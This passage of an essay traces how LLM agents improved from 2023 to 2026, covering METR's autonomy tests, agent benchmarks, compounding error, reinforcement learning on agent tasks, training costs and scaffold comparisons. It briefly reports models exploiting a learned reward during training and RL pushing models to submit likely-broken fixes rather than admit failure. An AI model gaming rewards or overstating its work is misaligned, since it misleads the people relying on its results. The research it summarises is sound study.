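This is a very clear example of software that is easy to write but doesn't achieve much. One programmer with a laptop wrote a plain loop that completed every task METR's agents had finished, and also set up a Bitcoin wallet. The comparison isn't exact, because the programmer improved the prompt while working through these same tasks and could veto or edit each command. But if METR's agents had succeeded because of their more elaborate software, the plain loop should have done much worse.

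A model could often do the parts of a job when a person coordinated them. The failure to write an agent is a little surprising, since GPT-4 had written the code for BabyAGI that spring, but Nakajima was there to say what to build and judge whether it worked. Similarly, a reader of METR's report gave the dog-counting task to ordinary ChatGPT, ran the scripts it wrote, passed back only the error messages, and got a reasonable count.

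### The first scores on four tests

Larger tests from 2023 gave similar results. The eight environments in AgentBench include a command line, databases, a card game, web shopping and the housework game. AgentBench has no human baseline, and Liu and colleagues scaled its scores so that the average model gets 1 on each environment. GPT-4 scored 4.01 overall and came first in six of the eight. It completed 78% of the housework tasks but only 42% of the command-line tasks, and Liu and colleagues judged that even GPT-4 was not good enough for practical use as an agent. Commercial models averaged 2.15, while freely downloadable models, all with 70 billion parameters or fewer, averaged 0.51.

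*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a system for managing an online store. The 812 tasks included finding out when the user last bought shampoo. Wherever possible, software checked the outcome instead of comparing the agent's clicks with a reference sequence. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the tasks, while computer science students completed 78% of a sample, taking an average of 110 seconds per task.

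Part of that gap came from a single sentence in the prompt. Some of the tasks were impossible by design, so the researchers at first told the model to stop if it believed a task could not be done. GPT-4 then gave up on 55% of the feasible tasks. Removing the sentence raised its overall score from 11.7% to 14.4%. An agent so sensitive to one instruction is hard to build on, but the small gain also shows that giving up too early was not the main problem. The human score needs a caveat too, because according to *WebATLAS* (2025), many of the original tasks cannot be performed at all, and later researchers often use a cleaned set of 165.

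GAIA provides the most direct test of AutoGPT. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions that are conceptually simple for people but take some combination of browsing, reading files and using tools, with a short answer that is easy to mark. One of the team worked at AutoGPT. People got 92% right and GPT-4 with plugins 15%. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), which presents a later agent, lists scores by difficulty level on the questions whose answers are secret:

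| Percentage correct | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7 | 1.9 | 0 | 4.0 |
| AutoGPT, using GPT-4 | 15.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4, with a person choosing its plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 14.6 |

AutoGPT, the GPT-4 wrapper that Bengio cited as proof, correctly answered 15 of the 300 questions in the secret set, while GPT-4 alone answered 12. When a person picked the right tools for each question, GPT-4 did almost three times as well as AutoGPT. So the tools were useful, but GPT-4 was bad at deciding for itself when and how to use them.

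*SWE-bench* (2023) collected 2,294 problems that users had reported and programmers had fixed in 12 popular Python projects. A model had to change the code to fix each problem. The best model, Claude 2, solved about 45 of them (1.96%). These models received a selection of files and wrote each fix in a single attempt, so the score reflects the models more than any program that runs them in a loop.

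These scores are now out of date. WebArena agents had reached at least 53% by the end of 2025 (*WebOperator*, 2025), and the top GAIA score was 93.36% in June 2026 (*CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness*, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes tests meant to last for years that models now saturate within months.

### Compounding error

The arithmetic behind the 50-step example also shows how long a task an agent can manage. With $n$ independent steps, a probability $p$ of getting each one right, and no way to repair a mistake,

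$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

Setting this equal to one half gives the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}.$$

| Chance of getting each step right | Success over 20 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | about 14 |
| 0.99 | 82% | about 69 |
| 0.999 | 98% | about 693 |

Under the approximation on the right, cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets the agent handle tasks about ten times as long. Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% would be barely noticeable in a chatbot, but it lets an agent handle tasks of 693 steps instead of 69. So an agent that was useless in 2023 might have needed only a modest improvement in reliability to become a good one.

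As a rough illustration, if each WebArena task took ten steps (a number chosen only for the example), a 14% success rate would mean getting about 82% of steps right, and the students' 78% would mean about 98%.

The biggest omission in this model is that agents can repair their errors. If an agent repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors before they do any damage, its effective error rate per step falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$. An agent that is right 95% of the time and repairs four out of five of its mistakes does as well as one that is right 99% of the time, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. So an agent can get much better at long tasks without making better first attempts. GPT-4's search for the soap is a small example of this.

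The assumption that steps fail independently is also wrong, and it probably made the 2023 agents look more reliable than they were, because one error made others more likely. Once the phishing agent had researched the wrong person, its email would fail however well it was written. After GPT-3.5 apologised and reopened cabinet 1, its history contained an example of that behaviour, which a model trained to continue text is liable to repeat. However, many real tasks can be done in several ways, so not every wrong step causes the agent to fail.

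A review of the field, *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), finds that success rates fall more than proportionally as tasks get longer and more complex. Compounding error would help explain this, but so would harder steps in the longer tasks. So a value of $p$ inferred from a benchmark score can't be treated as a property of the model.

### The wrong kind of system, or just an unreliable one?

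Some well-known researchers thought the problem was more fundamental than high error rates. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the same arithmetic to the tokens of an answer. In talks in 2023, he argued that if each token has some probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones, and nothing brings it back, then an answer of $n$ tokens is acceptable with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e$ at one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would be acceptable only 37% of the time. LeCun concluded that the problem came from generating text one token at a time, and that developers could not fix it without a major redesign.

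LeCun also objected that predicting text is not planning. A person deciding how to move a sofa imagines what will happen if they tilt it. LeCun's 2022 proposal for autonomous machines therefore has a separate "world model" that predicts the results of possible actions, a module that scores those results, and a planner that searches for the best sequence of actions. If LeCun was right, neither a wrapper nor a bigger language model supplies the missing part. In GAIA, Mialon, LeCun and colleagues make the related argument that general intelligence depends more on being as robust as an average person on simple questions than on passing ever harder exams.

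Subbarao Kambhampati, who has worked on automated planning for decades at Arizona State University, made a narrower objection that was easier to test. Kambhampati argued that a language model produces something that looks like a plan, drawing on the many plans in its training text, but can't by itself work out whether the plan would succeed. In 2023 Kambhampati's group gave GPT-4 standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order, and found that about 12% of its plans worked on average. The group then disguised the block problems by renaming the objects and actions while keeping the logic the same, and GPT-4's success rate fell below 5%. A system that was reasoning from the rules should have done about equally well under any names. Kambhampati's remedy was to have the model suggest plans and a separate, reliable program check them. (Kambhampati also co-wrote the 2024 critique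 of ReAct.)

Others attributed the same failures to unreliable models that nobody had trained for the job. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, written for Sequoia, Chen said the agents' planning was ahead of their ability to act reliably, which is nearly the opposite of Kambhampati's view. METR's runs fit either view. The plans looked sensible and the agents failed on the details, which supports Chen. But Kambhampati argued that plans that look sensible often don't work, and a plan to copy a web page from a summary of it could not have worked.

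The better evidence for the second diagnosis is that training already seemed to help. In the first version of their report, Kinniment and colleagues noted that the released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the pre-release version, which had received less training to be helpful and harmless. None of that training was aimed at these tasks. Liu and colleagues found that Vicuna, a model trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT, beat a Llama 2 chat model of the same size, 0.93 to 0.77. Both comparisons are small, and neither isolates training on long tasks.

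The two sides made different predictions. If LeCun was right, agents built on text predictors should have kept failing at long tasks however large the models became, and longer answers should have gone wrong more often. Kambhampati's argument implied that models would stay poor at planning unless something outside them checked their work. Kinniment and colleagues expected that further training of existing models could produce substantially more competent agents, even if that training wasn't directed at autonomy. They also did not rule out that models built with about 100 times more effective computing power could replicate on their own.

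So far, the case for unreliability has held up best. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that agents' time horizons have kept doubling. LeCun's token arithmetic has held up badly because it wrongly assumed that a model can't recover once its answer goes off track. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and these models do better with the extra text because they use some of it to find and correct mistakes. LeCun has not changed course, and left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models.

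Kambhampati's record is more mixed. In September 2024 his group tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 98% of the ordinary block problems and 53% of the disguised ones, on which no earlier language model had reached 5%. The group called this a large advance but treated o1 as a different kind of system from the language models the group had criticised. That distinction is a fair defence of the 2023 results, but it gives less support to the hope that the limits of language models would keep agents weak, since someone writing a wrapper can use o1 just as easily as GPT-4.

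The structural diagnosis still has supporters. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* argues that the failures are "a fundamental architectural limitation" that prompting and scaling won't solve, because agents query their environment like an oracle instead of working inside it as a lasting workspace. But its evidence includes GPT-4's 2023 score of 14% on WebArena, and it proposes improving the agent's workspace rather than replacing the language model. Kambhampati's outside checker has also become central to training, a use the 2023 argument didn't emphasise. Reinforcement learning needs something to score each attempt, and a program that can reliably tell a working answer from a broken one is ideal for that.

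## What did reinforcement learning add?

When GPT-3.5 kept reopening the same cabinet in the housework game, its parameters didn't change, so it was just as likely to get stuck in the next game. Reinforcement learning runs the agent's loop during training, and the outcome of each run changes the model that starts the next one. By 2026, companies routinely used it to build agents.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

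Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, used a typical version of the method. Each task starts from a bug report filed with a real software project. The model gets the report and a copy of the project's code, and works in a ReAct-style loop, running commands and editing files until it submits a fix. Software then runs tests on the result, and the attempt scores 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise. Without showing the model how to fix the bug, the training algorithm raises the probability of the actions in attempts that went well, lowers it for those in attempts that went badly, and repeats the process with the adjusted model.

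As a formula, let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ for the probability that the model picks action $a_t$ after the history $h_t$, which here includes the goal. A trajectory $\tau$ is the full record of one attempt, and $R(\tau)$ is its reward. Training looks for the parameters that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right],$$

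the average reward ($\mathbb{E}$) over the trajectories that the model produces with those parameters. When every reward is 0 or 1, this is just the success rate. After each batch of $N$ attempts, the algorithm updates the parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\bigl(a_t^{(i)} \mid h_t^{(i)}\bigr).$$

Here $a_t^{(i)}$ and $h_t^{(i)}$ are the action and the history at turn $t$ of attempt $i$. $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction of parameter change that makes that action more likely fastest, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The advantage, $A_i$, measures how much better attempt $i$ went than the others. The update makes the actions in that attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Practical versions also limit how far one update can shift any probability,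 because big jumps make training unstable.

A popular way to calculate the advantage, called group-relative policy optimisation or GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Suppose the model tries to fix a bug eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is $2/8 = 0.25$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only one attempt in eight had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a success changes the model more when successes are rare.

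If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. A model therefore has to succeed at least occasionally before reinforcement learning can make it succeed often, which is why the quality of the original model still matters so much.

The method is also inefficient, because every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model spends ten turns on the wrong file and then fixes the bug, the update makes the ten wasted turns more likely too. Training corrects this only over many attempts, because wasted turns appear more often in failures than in successes.

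But scoring whole attempts does train some skills that the agents of 2023 were bad at. An attempt in which the model notices and repairs a mistake scores as well as one without the mistake, and an attempt that ends in a loop scores nothing. Many teams discard attempts that overflow the context window because they seem like noise. In an experiment by Golubev and colleagues, these were often attempts in which the model had got stuck repeating itself. Discarding them meant that the model was never penalised for looping, so looping could become more common during training.

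### From WebGPT to Deep Research

OpenAI had trained a model to use a web browser a year before it released ChatGPT. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage and stop. GPT-3 couldn't use the browser without training because the commands were new to it. The team first trained it to imitate about 6,000 recordings of people answering questions with the browser. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the team trained another model to predict which answer people would prefer. This prediction served as the reward for reinforcement learning.

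Reinforcement learning improved the answers, but the best system did not use it. People preferred answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning to those from the imitation model 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Having the imitation model write 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted score did better, at 68%.

The method became much more important with o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the model kept improving as the company used more computing power for reinforcement learning. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, GPT-4o solved about a tenth of the problems and o1 solved 74%. These were not agent tasks, but according to OpenAI, o1 had learned to recognise and correct its own mistakes and to try another approach when one wasn't working, which agents also need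 to do during long tasks.

OpenAI kept its method secret, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a model that DeepSeek had trained only to predict text. They rewarded it for correct final answers to math, coding and logic problems and for following a simple format, without showing it any examples of how to reason. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its answers got longer, and words like "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. The model may have had a head start, because its pretraining data included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

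R1 improved most on the kind of task it had trained on. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, scored 39.2% on AIME, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 SWE-bench problems, the score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. Guo and colleagues had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because running the tests takes so long. R1 also couldn't use search engines or calculators, but Guo and colleagues expected to fix this in the next version, since it is "not hard to build an RL environment" for tool use.

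OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) presents an agent that browses the web for up to half an hour and writes a report. Shunyu Yao, the first author of the ReAct paper, was a core contributor. OpenAI trained the agent with the methods it had used for o1, on tasks that required a browser and Python. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the model learned even basic skills like clicking and scrolling through reinforcement learning. Some of its training tasks had a known answer. For more open-ended tasks, a second model graded the report against a list of criteria.

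Deep Research, which was trained with reinforcement learning, scored 67% on GAIA. AutoGPT had scored 5% on the same test, but the best agent before Deep Research had already reached 64%.

o3 followed two months later. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* describes a further tenfold increase in training compute and says the company used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to use tools as well as how. On GAIA, GPT-4 had been bad at choosing when to use a tool.

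Since then, developers have mostly increased the number and variety of environments. An environment is a computer set-up in which the model's actions have real effects, such as a copy of a code project or a simulated shop with its own database. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder in 20,000 environments in parallel. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker Xiaomi, describes training on about 120,000 coding tasks, three quarters of them from real projects.

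### The same model before and after

Most comparisons between an old model and a new one combine many changes. Isolating the effect of training requires keeping the tasks and the scaffold fixed and changing only the model's parameters. Golubev and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters.

They began with 7,249 bug-fixing tasks. The model attempted each one ten times, and they trained it to imitate its 6,548 successful attempts. Then they ran more than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, first with up to 40 turns per attempt and later with up to 80. All of this ran on 128 Nvidia H200 chips.

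| Stage | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | SWE-bench Verified, at least one success in ten | Newer problems, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.6% |
| After imitating its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% | 21.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, 40 turns | 35.7% | 54.6% | 31.2% |
| After reinforcement learning, 80 turns | 39.0% | 58.4% | 31.7% |

The newer problems date from June 2025 and were not in the training set, so the model had not simply memorised the fixes.

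Part of the gain is less impressive than it looks, because the original model's main problem was that it wrote commands in the wrong format. For example, it put several in one reply when the scaffold accepted only one. The imitation stage was largely meant to fix this. The same sort of failure ended half of the database runs in AgentBench. A scaffold that accepted more formats might have fixed some of the problem without any training.

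The later gains are harder to dismiss as greater consistency in fixing bugs the original model already knew how to fix. The trained model solved more problems in one attempt (39.0%) than the original solved in ten (31.0%). The original might have caught up given a hundred attempts, but someone would then have to pick out the one that worked.

If each task took 30 independent steps, raising the success rate from 11.4% to 39.0% would mean getting 96.9% of steps right instead of 93.0%. Because errors compound, more than tripling the success rate would require cutting the error rate per step by only a little more than half.

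Other teams got mixed results with reinforcement learning on the same benchmark. According to Golubev and colleagues' summary, DeepSWE, which uses a 32-billion-parameter model, rose from 23.0% to 42.2%, while SkyRL, a 14-billion-parameter agent, rose only from 18.0% to 21.6%. Some teams did about as well without reinforcement learning, by training a model to imitate a stronger one. SWE-agent-LM rose from 14.3% to 40.2% this way, and Skywork-SWE from 6.4% to 38.0%. These teams used different scaffolds, so small differences between their scores mean little.

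The pattern was similar in early 2026. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports 61.4% for a 32-billion-parameter agent after reinforcement learning, compared with 57.6% for the best agent of that size that had only learned by imitation. Training on agent tasks made these models into decent agents, and that training could be done by imitation or reinforcement learning. Imitation needs a better agent to copy, though, so it can help a weaker developer catch up but can't by itself produce the best agent in the world.

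All of these models were trained and tested on bug reports. It would matter more for Bengio's claim if training on some tasks produced an agent that was good at others. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) tests this. DeepSeek took a version of its model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning and trained it only on software-generated agent tasks. The model improved substantially on three benchmarks of tool use. Xiaomi also reports that training on code carried over to other kinds of task. These results are encouraging evidence of a general skill, but both come from the models' developers, and both sets of tests involve calling software tools with clear criteria for success.

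### Who can do this, and for how much?

AutoGPT's users could not have trained GPT-4 to be a better agent because they had no access to its weights, the parameters that training changes. The biggest difference between the two routes is that anyone who can send prompts to a model can write a wrapper for it, but only someone who has the weights can choose how to train it. Since then, companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have released strong models whose weights anyone can download.

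A developer also needs tasks that can be checked automatically and environments to run them in. Both are freely available for software. Golubev and colleagues started from a public collection of 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 projects, but discarded two thirds of them, including those with vague descriptions and those whose tests gave different results across 50 runs.

A language model can write training environments where no collection of them exists. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average cost of $4.10 per environment and $0.18 per task. Software engineering environments were the most expensive, at $11.80 each. At that price, 120,000 environments would cost about $1.4 million.

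The big developers have material that outsiders can't buy as easily. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes turning difficult coding sessions from the company's employees and outside partners, along with examples of the model's failures, into training tasks. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, treats a reliable and scalable collection of environments as a precondition for training agents.

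The third cost is computing power, which varies enormously. The table assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, as DeepSeek did.

| Training run | Model | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvFactory: tool use | 4 billion parameters | 30 | $60 |
| DeepSeek-R1: reasoning, no tools | 671 billion parameters | 147,000 | $294,000 |

*EnvFactory* (2026) trained a model to use tools for close to the lowest cost demonstrated. Its figure covers 10 hours of imitation and 20 hours of reinforcement learning. Generating 1,000 example runs took about 20 more hours, bringing the total to around $100. DeepSeek's figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the far larger cost of building the original model. The cost of Golubev and colleagues' run falls between the two. They don't give its total length, but at the same hourly price their 128 chips would cost about $43,000 a week.

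Training agents that search the web also means paying for the searches. *OffSeeker* (2026), which argues that research agents need more than live reinforcement learning, assumes 15 searches per task at $1 per thousand searches. At that rate, 100,000 practice attempts would cost $1,500 in search fees.

So money is not much of an obstacle for an organisation of any size. *QUEST* (2026), led by researchers at Ohio State University and run partly on a state supercomputer, trained a 35-billion-parameter research agent that approached or beat closed commercial agents on eight benchmarks. It also published its training recipe. *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025), from Salesforce, used reinforcement learning on an open 20-billion-parameter model and reached 28.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. OpenAI's Deep Research had set the record seven months earlier with 26.6%.

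Skill is a bigger obstacle. Partway through their run, Golubev and colleagues upgraded the software that generated the model's attempts, not knowing that the new version picked words differently. Scores rose at first, then fell after five to ten rounds. They recovered only when the team found the cause, and a hobbyist could easily have given up before then.

Training an agent is harder than building AutoGPT, which one person could write and anyone could run the same afternoon. But since about 2025 it has been easy in the sense that many organisations can do it without secret methods or a huge budget. A hundred dollars of training gives a small model some extra skill, but no published run has turned a small model into one of the best agents for a sum like that. The people best placed to make a dangerous agent by training are those who already have a very capable model, either because they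 built it or because someone released the weights.

### Why training is not the whole explanation

Wrappers worked better after 2023 partly because models had been trained to act, but the models also got better in other ways. Golubev and colleagues ran several newer and larger models in their own scaffold, without giving them any of the new training. DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.6%, about the same as their trained model, which had a tenth as many parameters. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 46.9%, well above both. These models had gone through other training after pretraining, so their scores don't show what pretraining can do alone. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored only 15.8%, so size didn't guarantee success. But someone who wanted a better agent in 2025 could often get one by putting a newer model in the old wrapper, as Bengio's argument implied.

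The overall pace of progress doesn't show a sudden break either. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had thought it plausible that scaled-up reinforcement learning would produce agents with eight-hour time horizons by the summer of 2025, but it didn't. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but "didn't involve any very large jumps", despite large increases in reinforcement learning. On METR's tasks, the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. At the 2025 rate, it would grow about 6.5 times in a year, compared with 3.3 times at the longer-run rate. Greenblatt thought even this faster growth might reflect a one-time bump from o3. Another Redwood Research post,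 *Trust me bro just one more RL scale*, concludes that reinforcement learning probably caused somewhat above-trend progress in 2025 but not a massive break in the trend.

Horizons were therefore already growing quickly before companies began training models heavily on agent tasks, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning suddenly made models agentic. But it may still have added a lot, because the earlier trend might not have continued without it. Greenblatt also observed that pretraining seemed to be giving weaker returns than it used to, and that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model. If so, reinforcement learning may have kept the trend going, though this can't be tested directly.

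The method also depends heavily on a good check. A program can check whether a restaurant booking went through, but not whether the six guests will enjoy the place. Guo and colleagues tried a weaker check, using a model's prediction of human preferences as the reward. The reward kept rising while the performance of the model being trained fell on coding problems, because it learned to exploit errors in the prediction. They then used such rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final training stage. They expect reinforcement learning to surpass people at any task that a program can reliably check, and consider other tasks, such as writing, an open problem. OpenAI's results fit this: people strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics and coding, but not for some writing tasks.

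Grading answers against a list of criteria, as OpenAI did for Deep Research, extends reinforcement learning to less clear-cut work, but it risks training the model to score well without answering better. Agents in late 2026 still do worse on work that calls for judgment than on work that a test can check.

Reinforcement learning can encourage the wrong behavior even when the check is reliable. In Golubev and colleagues' set-up, a broken fix and an honest admission of failure both score 0, so submitting a fix never scores worse than admitting failure. They found that this encourages the model to act confidently and submit a fix even when it is unlikely to work.

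## Did the improvement come from the model or from the software around it?

Agents improved a lot after 2023, but so did the scaffolds that run them. If a simple loop is enough once the model is good, then Bengio was right that the wrapper is easy to build, but he said so before models were good enough for it to work. If a good agent needs elaborate engineering, then adding agency was never easy, and someone who obtained a very strong model would still have most of the work to do.

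A clean test holds either the model or the software fixed, by running several models in the same scaffold or the same model in several scaffolds. Comparing AutoGPT with a 2026 agent doesn't settle the question, because both the model and the software are different.

### What scaffolds added in 2023 and 2024

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure the value of scaffolds and other add-ons. They converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Suppose developers train a model with compute $C$, and an add-on raises its score. Let $C'$ be the compute it would take to train a plain model that reaches the higher score. The compute-equivalent gain is then

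$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

For example, Toolformer is a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Most of the add-ons that Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

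They estimated a gain of more than 10 for agents, based on a single comparison on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. LATS, an agent that explores many possible actions as a branching tree and scores each branch, did better with GPT-3.5 than GPT-4 did on its own, and they estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train. They ran no experiments of their own and warned that they did not have high confidence in any individual estimate.

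Later tests did not support the agent estimate. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) ran several well-known agents five times each on HumanEval and compared them with very simple baselines. One baseline, called warming, asks the model again if its code fails the example tests, up to five times, with slightly more randomness in later tries.

| System | Problems solved | Cost for all 164 problems |
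|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| LATS with GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | $9.49 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |

In Kapoor and colleagues' test, LATS with GPT-3.5 scored nine points lower than GPT-4 alone, so this comparison no longer implies a tenfold gain. Reflexion had comfortably beaten GPT-4 alone in its developers' own test, but it did slightly worse in this one. Kapoor and colleagues used newer versions of both models, but when they repeated the test with the versions from June 2023, LATS with GPT-3.5 and Reflexion still scored lower than GPT-4 alone.

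HumanEval is not a great test of agents, though, because a good model can solve most of its problems on the first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether planning and reflection would help on harder work, such as the real bug reports in SWE-bench.

The software around the model made a big difference in fixing reported bugs. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 SWE-bench tasks and changed only the software around it. When GPT-4 Turbo received the files most likely to matter and had one attempt at a fix, it solved 2.7% of the tasks. In a loop with an ordinary command line, it solved 11%. With SWE-agent, an interface the team designed for language models, it solved 18%. SWE-agent showed the model at most 100 lines of a file at a time, shortened old results, and rejected edits that broke the code's syntax.

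The details of the interface mattered a lot. Without the special editing command, the score fell from 18% to 10.3%. The model scored lower with a search tool that showed results one at a time, as a human's text editor does (12.0%), than with no search tool (15.7%), because it tended to go through every result and use up its budget. Designing a good interface took skill and experimentation, so the evidence in 2024 favoured the view that a good wrapper was hard to write.

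*Agentless*, from the same summer (2024), was even stronger evidence against the simple loop. It used ordinary software to lead the model through three fixed phases (find the faulty code, write a fix, check the fix), so the model never decided what to do next. This solved 32% of the 300 tasks, more than any open-source agent at the time, at a cost of $0.70. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares the two approaches using the same model, GPT-4o, which scored 23.2% in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless. So in 2024, a developer who wanted a language model to fix bugs was often better off giving it less autonomy.

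### A hundred lines of Python

Members of the SWE-agent team later asked whether a scaffold 100 times smaller could work nearly as well. According to the project page of *mini-swe-agent*, the agent is 100 lines of Python, plus about 100 more of supporting code. It is even simpler than AutoGPT, and gives the model only a command line, with no special editor or search tool. The software never trims the history.

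With Gemini 3 Pro, mini-SWE-agent solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% of a different selection of SWE-bench problems with similar software. The scores aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is far too large for the choice of problems to explain. SWE-bench now uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models because it is "just a simple ReAct agent loop", so little of a model's success with it can come from the scaffold.

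The models also improved quickly with this scaffold held fixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models released in the same year.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports the most careful test of both kinds. Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, Anthropic's commercial Claude Code, and the open-source OpenCode. They also reran unchanged combinations of model and scaffold, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The table shows results for three of the models on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that human annotators had judged to take more than an hour. Each entry is the number of tasks solved in one complete run.

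| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

The table's rows show different models, and its columns show different scaffolds. Within mini-SWE-agent, the better model solved more than twice as many tasks. Changing the scaffold changed Claude Opus 5.5's result by at most two tasks. On 391 easier tasks, it scored 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode.

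Across the seven models, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as rerunning the same model and scaffold. Swapping the model changed 26%. The scaffold mattered more in some cases. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds on the easier tasks, apparently because it did not let the model continue an answer that hit the length limit. No scaffold was best for every model.

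Liu and Han also tested progress in scaffolds directly by running Claude Opus 5 in a version of Claude Code from a year earlier. The model came within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks. Anthropic had released many versions in between, but the extra year of engineering gave an up-to-date model almost no benefit on this test.

METR found much the same with its time horizon measurements. It normally uses simple scaffolds, and some readers suspected that commercial products would do much better. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own scaffolds with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, running GPT-5. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of random resamplings of the data, essentially a tie. Codex did so in only 14.5%, but neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison may be slightly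 unfair to the products, which companies build for people who check in on the work. For example, GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

### The case for the scaffold

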